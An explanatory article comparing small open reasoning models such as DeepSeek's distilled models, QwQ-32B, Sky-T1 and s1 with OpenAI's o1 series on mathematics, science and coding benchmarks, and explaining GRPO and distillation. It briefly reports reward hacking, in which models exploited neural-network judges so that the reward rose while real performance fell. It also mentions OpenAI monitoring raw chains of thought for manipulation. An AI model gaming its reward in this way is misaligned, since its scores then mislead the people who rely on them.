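# Small Open Reasoning Models That Match Earlier Frontier Scores by Thinking at Length

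## What small open reasoning models are and what they were compared with

A small open reasoning model is a language model that anyone can download and run on one or a few graphics cards, and that writes out its reasoning at length before answering. The first well-known examples came from the Chinese companies Alibaba, in November 2024, and DeepSeek, in January 2025. By the end of 2025, models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters had matched scores in mathematics and programming that only the best closed models had reached some months earlier.

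Small open reasoning models are relevant to how fast advanced AI spreads. A company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. If skill in mathematics and code spreads to freely available models within months, skill in biology or hacking may too, though high scores in a mathematics contest do not show that it does.

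### Parameters, tokens and chains of thought

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which largely determines what hardware it needs. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-centre graphics card. DeepSeek's main model, R1, has 671 billion parameters. It uses only 37 billion for any one step, but all of them have to be in memory, which takes a server full of cards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, covers this large model and six small ones of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek's claim to match OpenAI's best model in mathematics was about the large model.

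A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. It produces one token at a time, computing each from all the tokens before it, so a longer answer takes more computation.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so users can run it privately and train it further without anyone's permission. The developer may still keep the training data and code secret. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepSeek's models under "open weights" only, whereas the paper's own 32-billion-parameter model comes with its training data and code as well. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and customers send it questions over the internet.

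The chain of thought is the written working that precedes a model's answer. It began as a way of phrasing prompts, which the programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces to a May 2022 paper on asking models to "think step by step". The working helps because intermediate results become input for later steps. Reasoning models are trained to routinely write long working, with checks, abandoned approaches and fresh starts, while ordinary chat models write a short one at most. DeepSeek achieved this through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. In the company's purest version of the experiment, the score depended only on a correct final answer and a tidy format, yet the chains still grew steadily longer during training.

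DeepSeek compared its reasoning model R1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's chat model of the time, on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%, while R1 wrote 8,793 and solved 61.8%. R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. The two models differ in many ways besides how much they write, so a fairer comparison is between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that shares its base. On the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%.

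### OpenAI's o1 series

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts them as the first reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computing while answering. This gave developers a second way to improve a model besides making it bigger. The post already included scores for the finished o1, which reached ChatGPT users in early December. OpenAI (2024) then published improved scores on 17 December, when it made a newer version available to programmers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, except for Codeforces, which is a rating.

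| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat model) | 9.3 | 60.3 | 50.6 | 808 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 | 1258 |
| o1-mini | 70.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 1650 |
| o1, September figures | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 | 1673 |
| o1, December version | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 | not given |

Other developers quickly adopted the method. Every model that has since set a record on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, is a reasoning model. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without long reasoning have gained 6. On this index, o1 scores 143 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162, so the frontier that small models caught up with in 2025 is far behind the current one.

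OpenAI showed o1's users a model-written summary of its chain of thought instead of the raw chain, whereas DeepSeek's models show their chains in full. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the raw chain for signs of manipulation. This would work only if the chain had not been trained to follow company policy or suit users' tastes, and the company considered a chain without that training unfit to display. It also cited competitive advantage, since rivals could have used the raw chains as training examples. OpenAI disclosed little about o1's training beyond the use of large-scale reinforcement learning, and Muennighoff and colleagues link the many attempts to replicate the model to this lack of disclosure.

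Developers of small models often chose o1-mini as the model to beat. OpenAI (2024) presented it as a smaller model, 80% cheaper than o1-preview, whose early training focused on science and mathematics. It nearly equals o1 on AIME and Codeforces, but on GPQA Diamond, a science test, it trails even o1-preview by 13 points, which OpenAI attributed to a lack of broad world knowledge. Beating o1-mini is therefore a weaker claim than matching o1. Compared with o1-preview, o1-mini is much harder to beat in mathematics but easier to beat in science. Its results also show that a smaller model could come close to frontier scores in mathematics as early as September 2024. OpenAI published no parameter counts, so how much smaller it is is not publicly known.

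### The tests

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students. Each year has 30 problems across two papers. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it and a blind guess is almost never right. The problems require little knowledge beyond school algebra, geometry, counting and number theory, but they take many correct steps to solve, which suits models that write at length. Only the final answer is marked, so a model can get full credit for bad reasoning or none for a sound argument with a slip in the last line. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points of a year's score, so small gaps between models mean little.

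MATH-500 is easier. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) created it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* by moving 4,500 test problems from an existing collection of competition mathematics into their training data and keeping the remaining 500 for testing. Marking is again based only on the final answer, and they warn that solutions with faulty reasoning can pass. By September 2024, OpenAI considered the collection no longer able to distinguish the best models. A model at 93% is nine problems behind o1's first published score, and some of that gap may come from memorization, since the problems have been public for years. DeepSeek removed any training passage that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question, but concedes that this filter misses paraphrases.

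GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, with four options per question. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions, and the Diamond set keeps the 198 that two other experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. On the full set, non-experts scored 34% with more than half an hour per question and free use of the web, while guessing yields 25%. Scores depend on both knowledge and reasoning, in proportions that vary by subject. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's physics score rose from 59.5% to 92.8%, its chemistry score from 40.2% to 64.7%, and its biology score only from 61.6% to 69.2%. The biology result is uncertain because only 19 questions cover the subject, but a good overall score is clearly not a measure of biological skill. Scores are also now crowded near the top of the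 scale, and the best on the leaderboard in Mercor's *GPQA Diamond* is 94.2%.

For programming, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from contest websites and records the date each appeared, so that memorisation can be detected. For each problem, a model has to write a program that passes all of about 17 unseen tests. Jain and colleagues found that an earlier DeepSeek model did markedly worse on problems published after August 2023, and GPT-4o on those from November 2023 on, which suggests that both had been trained on the older ones. Only problems newer than the model should count. A LiveCodeBench score therefore means little without its time window, and scores from different windows are not comparable. DeepSeek used problems from August 2024 to January 2025.

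Codeforces is one of those contest websites, and it gives human competitors a rating on the Elo system, familiar from chess. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, show how to place a model on the same scale. They enter the model's results into a past contest with *n* human participants, note its rank *m*, and solve for the rating *r* in

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r - r_i)/400}}$$

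Each term is the probability that a participant with rating *r_i* finishes ahead of a competitor rated *r*. Someone rated 400 points higher would finish ahead ten times in eleven. The right-hand side is the expected number of people ahead of the model, and *r* is the rating at which this number matches the model's rank. The measure rewards fast, correct programs and gives more weight to hard problems. It also slightly favors models, since Quan and colleagues assume that a model submits within the first minute and so incurs no time penalty.

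A model's rating depends heavily on the test set-up. Quan and colleagues submitted o1-mini's programs to the contest website itself, allowed eight attempts per problem over 54 contests, and rated the model at 1578. OpenAI simulated contests and reported a rating of 1650 for o1-mini. DeepSeek used ten mid-level contests with its own test cases and got 1820. DeepSeek rates its 32-billion-parameter model at 1691, which is higher than the first two figures for o1-mini but lower than the third.

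### What counts as a match

Most published scores are pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. A model chooses its words partly at random, so careful testers draw several attempts at each problem and average them:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

where *k* is the number of attempts and *p_i* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek used 64 attempts on AIME and GPQA Diamond, 16 on MATH-500 and 8 on LiveCodeBench. Majority voting uses the same attempts differently: it keeps the most frequent answer and marks only that.

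Suppose a test has two problems and a model makes eight attempts at each. On the first problem, it gets the right answer three times and gives five different wrong answers. On the second, it gets the right answer twice and gives the same wrong answer six times. Its pass@1 is 31%, because five of its sixteen attempts are correct. Majority voting takes the most common answer to each problem, so it gets the first right and the second wrong and scores 50%. Voting helps when the wrong answers differ from one another, but it can hurt when the model keeps making the same mistake.

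On AIME 2024, o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt per problem and 83.3% with a majority vote among 64 attempts. It reached 93% when a separate scoring program picked the best of 1,000 attempts. A small model that matches o1's single-attempt score by voting among 64 attempts may therefore still be weaker than o1.

OpenAI's figures for o1-preview show how easily single-attempt and majority-vote scores get mixed up. The model's AIME score was 44.6% in September 2024 and 42.0% in the announcement of 17 December. Three days later, when OpenAI presented its next model, o3, a chart that Willison described in his live notes put o1-preview at 56.7%, which is the majority-vote figure from September. Alibaba's first reasoning model scored 50.0%, which is above the first two figures and below the third.

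Answer length affects the comparison, as does the number of attempts. DeepSeek let every model write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and a lower limit would cut some chains of reasoning off before they reached a conclusion. A small model also loses part of its cost advantage if it needs far more tokens than a large one. Using more tokens does not always raise a score much. Sixteen GPT-4o attempts at the 2024 competition problems used more tokens in total than one R1 attempt, but voting among them barely improved GPT-4o's score.

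A claim that a small open model "matches the frontier" has to specify the earlier model, the test, the attempts and tokens each side had, and who measured the scores. DeepSeek ran o1-mini itself and got 63.6% on AIME, six points below OpenAI's figure. For o1 it copied OpenAI's numbers, because the service was hard to reach from mainland China. Test procedure can also change a score by as much as the gaps between the models being compared. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that reordering the options on GPQA Diamond, or moving the correct one, mostly shifted results by more than 5 points. When Epoch AI runs the same test, it gives no credit for answers in the wrong format, so a model that formats its answers badly can score below random guessing.

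Epoch AI compared its own runs of GPQA Diamond with the reported scores of eight developers' best models and found no significant difference for any of them. For R1, DeepSeek reported 71.5% and the independent run gave 71.7%. Seven of the reported scores came from the developers themselves, and the eighth came from an outside tester and was endorsed by Mistral, the model's developer. The check included no small models, because Epoch AI chose each developer's best model, and it covered no mathematics or programming tests. Outsiders can also no longer repeat the original comparisons through OpenAI's API, because OpenAI has retired o1-preview and o1-mini from it.

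## The scores that developers reported

Alibaba released the first well-known small open reasoning model eleven weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the AIME 2024 scores that developers reported for such models rose from 50% to 96%, although the model that scored 96% had access to tools. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, rose less, and none of the small models in the table below reaches the 73.3% that o1-preview scored in September 2024.

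### The releases

Alibaba's Qwen team published QwQ-32B-Preview on 27 November 2024. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, noted its open licence and a 20-gigabyte compressed version, less than a third of the full size. Alibaba reported 50.0% on AIME and 90.6% on MATH-500, both above o1-preview's scores. It also reported 65.2% on GPQA and 50.0% on LiveCodeBench, but DeepSeek reported lower scores for the same model, 54.5% on GPQA Diamond and 41.9% on LiveCodeBench. Using LiveCodeBench problems from different time windows could explain the gap on that test. The GPQA gap is harder to explain, unless Alibaba used a different part of the test.

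In mid-January 2025, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1-32B-Preview, which it had trained for less than $450. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) reported that the model outperformed o1 in mathematics, but the group's own announcement, *Sky-T1*, compared it with the weaker o1-preview. The group also tried models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and saw only modest improvements.

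DeepSeek reported much higher scores at those sizes later that month. Alongside R1, it released six small models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's outputs. Their names give the teacher, the original model and the size, as in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% on AIME, 12 points higher than Sky-T1, which has more than four times as many parameters.

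Two more 32-billion-parameter models soon followed, both with published training data. Bespoke-32B learned from 17,000 of R1's solutions and reached 63.3% on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues' s1-32B learned from only 1,000 examples and reached 56.7%, or 50.0% without a technique that makes it reason longer.

Alibaba released the final version of QwQ-32B on 5 March 2025. The company claimed performance "comparable to DeepSeek-R1", a model with 20 times as many parameters (Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*). *Compact Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports AIME scores of 79.5% for QwQ-32B and 79.8% for R1. *QwQ Max Preview*, an unofficial page, gives LiveCodeBench scores of 63.4% for QwQ-32B and 65.9% for R1.

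Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning and Alibaba's Qwen3 family followed at the end of April 2025. In August, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, named after their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. OpenAI reported that the smaller one scored 96.0% on AIME 2024 and 98.7% on AIME 2025. The model had tools for both tests, which can include a program that runs code, so these scores are not comparable with the other AIME scores here.

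Small models have continued to appear since. In November 2026, Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model, on a laptop. Scores for these later models are often hard to compare with the older ones. Wizwand's leaderboard *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME 2024 (pass@16)* lists 89.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version of Mistral's Ministral 3 and 83.7% for a Qwen3 model of the same size. Pass@16 normally counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so it is much easier to score highly on than pass@1. On the same test, the full R1 solved 79.8% of problems in a single attempt and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts.

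A dash in the table marks a missing score. Where DeepSeek and another company report different scores for that company's model, the table lists both, with the company's own first. The Codeforces rating for o1-preview comes from OpenAI's simulation, and the ratings for the open models come from DeepSeek's. The rating for o1-mini was higher in DeepSeek's simulation than in OpenAI's.

| Model | Released | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
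|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 | – | 1258 |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 70.0 / 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1650 / 1820 |
| o1, December version | Dec 2024 | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 | 63.4 | 2061 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Nov 2024 | 50.0 | 90.6 | 65.2 / 54.5 | 50.0 / 41.9 | 1316 |
| Sky-T1-32B-Preview | Jan 2025 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Jan 2025 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
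| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Jan 2025 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Jan 2025 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Jan 2025 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Jan 2025 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Jan 2025 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Bespoke-32B | early 2025 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 | – | – |
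| s1-32B | early 2025 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | Mar 2025 | 79.5 | – | – | 63.4 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | Aug 2025 | 96.0 (tools) | – | 71.5 | – | – |

### Why o1-mini has two AIME scores

The 70.0% comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, and the 63.6% from DeepSeek's comparison tables. DeepSeek did not explain the difference. It seems to have run o1-mini on some tests and copied OpenAI's results on others. Its tables include o1-mini scores on several Chinese-language tests that are missing from OpenAI's announcement, but its o1-mini scores on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond match OpenAI's exactly.

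The most likely cause of the difference between OpenAI's and DeepSeek's scores for o1-mini is the amount of computation. OpenAI wrote in its main post on o1 that, unless it stated otherwise, it had tested o1 at the maximal setting for computation while answering. If it did the same for o1-mini, outside customers may have had a version that reasoned for less time. Chance may also have contributed. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each problem, while OpenAI's 70.0% is exactly 21 problems out of 30, which a single run could produce. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, got 60.3% on AIME, closer to DeepSeek's figure.

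Several comparisons depend on which of the two figures is used. DeepSeek's models with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters all beat 63.6% by at least six points, and Bespoke-32B matches it. If the figure is 70.0%, the 14-billion-parameter model falls just short, the 70-billion-parameter model ties, the 32-billion-parameter model leads by less than one problem, and Bespoke-32B trails by two. DeepSeek's 63.6% is the fairer figure for judging its own models, because the same team tested both sides. OpenAI's 70.0% is a better guide to what the best closed models could do in September 2024.

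### Mathematics against science and code

DeepSeek's scores show that its six small models caught up unevenly with earlier frontier models. The next table gives each model's score minus o1-preview's in mathematics and science, and minus o1-mini's in code, where DeepSeek tested o1-mini but not o1-preview. Differences are in percentage points, except for Codeforces, which uses rating points.

| Distilled model | AIME 2024, against o1-preview | MATH-500, against o1-preview | GPQA Diamond, against o1-preview | LiveCodeBench, against o1-mini | Codeforces, against o1-mini |
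|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | −15.7 | −1.6 | −39.5 | −36.9 | −866 |
| Qwen-7B | +10.9 | +7.3 | −24.2 | −16.2 | −631 |
| Llama-8B | +5.8 | +3.6 | −24.3 | −14.2 | −615 |
| Qwen-14B | +25.1 | +8.4 | −14.2 | −0.7 | −339 |
| Qwen-32B | +28.0 | +8.8 | −11.2 | +3.4 | −129 |
| Llama-70B | +25.4 | +9.0 | −8.1 | +3.7 | −187 |

Every model with at least 7 billion parameters beats o1-preview on both mathematics tests, but none of them beats it on GPQA Diamond, the science test. The smallest model almost equals o1-preview on MATH-500 but scores only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing yields 25%. o1-mini scores lower than o1-preview on GPQA Diamond, yet still beats every model below 32 billion parameters.

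Part of this contrast could come from DeepSeek's starting models, since it built the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions on Qwen models that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. However, the 8-billion-parameter version comes from a general-purpose Llama model and has almost the same pattern of scores as the 7-billion-parameter one. Other developers' training also raised mathematics scores far more than science scores. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1-32B from a Qwen chat model that scored 26.7% on AIME and 49.0% on GPQA Diamond. Their model scored 30 points higher on AIME but less than 11 points higher on GPQA Diamond.

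A likely reason is that small models hold fewer facts. Long reasoning can make up for a weak first attempt at an algebra problem, but it cannot supply a chemical property that the model never learned. The closed models fit this explanation. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 47.0% for o1 and 7.0% for o1-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, although their mathematics scores are close. DeepSeek did not publish SimpleQA scores for its small models, so the evidence for them is indirect, but size seems to matter more for science than for mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter model is slightly worse than the 32-billion-parameter one on AIME and three points better on GPQA Diamond.

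OpenAI's two open-weight models show a similar difference. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, scores 96.6% on AIME 2024 with tools, 0.6 points more than gpt-oss-20b. On GPQA Diamond without tools, it scores 80.1%, which is 8.6 points more. AIME exaggerates the contrast, because both models score close to full marks, which leaves little room for a gap. Even so, gpt-oss-20b equals the full R1's 71.5% on GPQA Diamond with about one thirtieth of the parameters, so small models did improve in science during 2025.

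Model size matters a great deal in programming. In DeepSeek's tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 8 points below o1-mini on AIME, 11 below on GPQA Diamond and 16 below on LiveCodeBench. The 14-billion-parameter model did almost as well as o1-mini on LiveCodeBench, and the two largest models did better. These three models compare less well with o1-mini on Codeforces. The 14-billion-parameter model's rating is 339 points below o1-mini's, so the Elo formula implies that it would finish ahead of o1-mini about one time in eight. The 32-billion-parameter model would do so about one time in three.

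It is still unclear why the small models' results on the two programming tests differ. Codeforces gives more weight to hard problems, so the models might do well on LiveCodeBench because of its easier ones. Sky-T1's developers found the opposite pattern when they split LiveCodeBench by difficulty. Their model scored 6.6 points below o1-preview on the easy problems but slightly above it, by less than two points, on the medium and hard ones. Sky-T1 is a different model and its leads were small, so its results don't rule out the easier problems as the explanation.

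### Which claims of parity hold

DeepSeek's own figures support its claim that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is comparable to o1-mini well. It gave the models the same token limit, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored higher on four of the five tests, though its lead on GPQA Diamond amounts to about four questions. o1-mini scored higher on Codeforces, so *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, another DeepLearning.AI article, was wrong to report that DeepSeek's model beat it on every test. DeepSeek made a similar mistake when it described its 7-billion-parameter model as better than GPT-4o "across the board", since GPT-4o is ahead on GPQA Diamond in DeepSeek's own table, by 49.9% to 49.1%.

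DeepSeek could have made a stronger claim about mathematics. OpenAI's first published AIME score for o1 was 74.4%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 72.6%, a difference of less than one problem. With majority voting among 64 attempts, o1, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B all scored 83.3%. By January, a model with 7 billion parameters had therefore matched o1's September voting score, although its single-attempt score was 19 points lower. The improved o1 of December is still well ahead of all six distilled models in single attempts.

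Alibaba's claim that QwQ-32B is comparable to R1 holds for AIME, where their scores differ by a tenth of a problem. QwQ-32B also matches the December version of o1 on AIME, less than three months after OpenAI published that version's scores. Its reported LiveCodeBench score is the same as o1's, but equal scores in mathematics and programming contests do not show that the models are equally good at science.

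In March 2025, Qwen also presented QwQ-32B as competitive with o1-mini, which OpenAI had already begun replacing with o3-mini in ChatGPT on 31 January. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics, programming and science at medium effort. At high effort, it reached a Codeforces rating of 2073 and 77.0% on GPQA Diamond.

Claims that a model beats o1-preview in mathematics depend even more on the choice of comparison model, because OpenAI released o1-mini, which is stronger in mathematics, on the same day as o1-preview. On AIME, QwQ-32B-Preview scores 5 points above o1-preview but 20 points below OpenAI's figure for o1-mini. Muennighoff and colleagues advertised that s1-32B beats o1-preview by up to 27%, a relative figure that comes from dividing 56.7 by 44.6. The difference is 12 percentage points, or fewer than four problems, and o1-mini again scores higher.

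Sky-T1's lead over o1-preview is even weaker. The Berkeley group reported 43.3% on AIME and 82.4% on MATH-500 for Sky-T1, against 40.0% and 81.4% for o1-preview. The AIME difference is one problem. OpenAI's own figures for o1-preview are 44.6% and 85.5%, which put Sky-T1 behind on both tests. On its code page, under the name NovaSky-AI, the group later raised the MATH-500 scores to 86.4% for Sky-T1 and 92.2% for QwQ-32B-Preview, an increase of almost 7 points for QwQ, but left o1-preview at 81.4%. Sky-T1's apparent lead on MATH-500 therefore grew from one point to five, though it would be less than one point against OpenAI's figure.

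A developer can make its model look good in both subjects by comparing it with o1-preview in mathematics and o1-mini in science. DeepSeek's table for its small models includes o1-mini but not o1-preview or o1. In that table, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B narrowly beats o1-mini on GPQA Diamond with 62.1%, but o1-preview had scored 11 points higher four months earlier.

DeepSeek also called it remarkable that its 1.5-billion-parameter model surpassed the best closed models in mathematics. The comparison was with two chat models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 9.3% and 16.0% on AIME, while DeepSeek's model scored 28.9%. OpenAI's o1-mini scored more than twice as high as DeepSeek's model on the same test. On LiveCodeBench, the small model solved 16.9% of the problems, about half as many as GPT-4o.

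OpenAI compared gpt-oss-20b with stronger models, including its closed models o3 and o4-mini. On AIME 2024 with tools, o3 scored 95.2%, gpt-oss-20b 96.0% and o4-mini 98.7%. These scores differ by at most about one problem, which is too little to rank the models. On GPQA Diamond without tools, gpt-oss-20b scored 12 points below o3 and 10 below o4-mini. It also scored about four questions below o1-preview, which was then almost a year old.

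## Training experiments: how long reasoning was passed to small models

DeepSeek's six small models learned to reason at length by imitating reasoning written by a much larger model, which had itself learned through trial and error, or reinforcement learning. This imitation, called distillation, takes much less computing power than reinforcement learning, and it gave better results when DeepSeek tried both on the same 32-billion-parameter model. Distillation can also work with very few examples, which has led some researchers to argue that small models can already reason and that training only brings out that ability. Later experiments support this view for short runs of reinforcement learning, but less so for distillation from a stronger model.

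### Reinforcement learning in R1

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that had not yet learned to act as a chatbot. It trained this model by reinforcement learning alone and called the result R1-Zero. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write a group of *G* answers to the same question, gives each a reward, and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

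$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *r_i* is the reward for answer *i*, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *A_i* is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would get only +0.58 and the wrong one would get −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

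*DeepSeek-R1* gives the full quantity that training tries to increase, averaged over many questions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big)$$

The ratio *ρ_i* is the probability of answer *i* under the current model, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a set range in one update. *D_i* penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which is difficult when a model may reverse its reasoning halfway through. In DeepSeek's test, the older algorithm did nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit is that it needs less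 computation and is easier to run.

DeepSeek used fixed rules to set R1-Zero's rewards. A program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that put the reasoning and the final answer between the right tags. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such judges. When DeepSeek later used a neural network to score helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. Fixed rules only work for questions with checkable answers, so DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs.

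Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek attributes the longer answers solely to the model's own adaptation, but at step 8,200 the company also doubled the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536, and length and accuracy both jumped. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000, so the higher limit may have contributed to that too.

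The base model had probably also seen similar reasoning during pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining data contained a large amount of mathematics and code, and many answers written by OpenAI's models that it had unintentionally collected from the web.

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of R1-Zero's chains, which human annotators and another model had rewritten in a more natural style. It then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. The conversational "I" in R1's reasoning comes largely from this rewriting, and DeepSeek warns against taking it as a sign of human-like intelligence.

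### Distillation step by step

DeepSeek produced the training data for its small models partway through training R1. After the first round of reinforcement learning, it had the unfinished R1 write several answers to each question in a large set. It kept only correct answers and removed those whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples. It then added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, some of them taken from the training data for its chat model V3.

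DeepSeek then fine-tuned each small model on the whole set, going through it two or three times. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the quantity

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *x* is the question and *y_t* is token number *t* of the teacher's answer. The student becomes better at predicting each token of the answer from the tokens before it. Nobody scores the student's own attempts. The student does, however, get a target for every token, whereas GRPO gives a single reward for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. The full set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens.

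Mathematics makes up 49% of the examples and code 26%. Only 10,124 examples, just over 1%, are about science. The small share of science could be another reason, besides small models' limited factual knowledge, why the distilled models did worse on GPQA Diamond than on mathematics.

DeepSeek stopped after fine-tuning the small models because it wanted to show what distillation could do by itself. It expected that reinforcement learning could improve them substantially.

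### The two methods on the same model

DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B-Base, the model it used to make R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. After more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled version scored 72.6%. The distilled version also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench, 7 on GPQA Diamond and 3 on MATH-500. At 512 answers per step, the reinforcement learning run generated more than five million answers, over six times as many as the distillation set contains.

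This result shows how much a strong teacher helps, but it does not account for all the compute each method used, because the distilled model benefited from reinforcement learning on a teacher with 20 times as many parameters. DeepSeek also reports only one run that applied reinforcement learning directly to a model of this size, and a different recipe might have done better.

Even so, 47.0% is slightly above o1-preview's 44.6%. DeepSeek matched o1-preview on AIME with a published base model and no teacher, unless the base model had already learned from another reasoning model's output during pretraining. To rule this out, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, the scores were 18.1%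 and 4.6%.

Reinforcement learning does not work on every small model. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion- and a 16-billion-parameter model failed. The answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. Qwen2-Math-7B may have done better because Alibaba had specialised it for mathematics.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B is the main reason to doubt that distillation is always better at this size. It scored 7 points higher on AIME than DeepSeek's distilled model, and Alibaba credits its performance to reinforcement learning. If Alibaba started from an ordinary base model and used only reinforcement learning, then DeepSeek's 47.0% reflects its particular training recipe more than a limit on 32-billion-parameter models. But Alibaba may have first fine-tuned QwQ-32B on long chains of thought from a stronger model, which would make it an example of distillation followed by reinforcement learning,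 the combination that DeepSeek recommended but did not try. Alibaba has not disclosed enough about the training to show which method it used.

### Training on a thousand examples

Muennighoff and colleagues tested how little data distillation needs. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics competitions, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They then reduced the set to 1,000 examples, called s1K, in three stages:

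- **Quality:** They removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. From these they picked 384 examples directly, because they trusted the sources.
- **Difficulty:** They dropped every question that either of two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, could already answer. This left 24,496.
- **Diversity:** They sorted the questions by field, repeatedly chose a field at random, and drew a question from it, favouring those with long chains of thought. The final set covers 50 fields.

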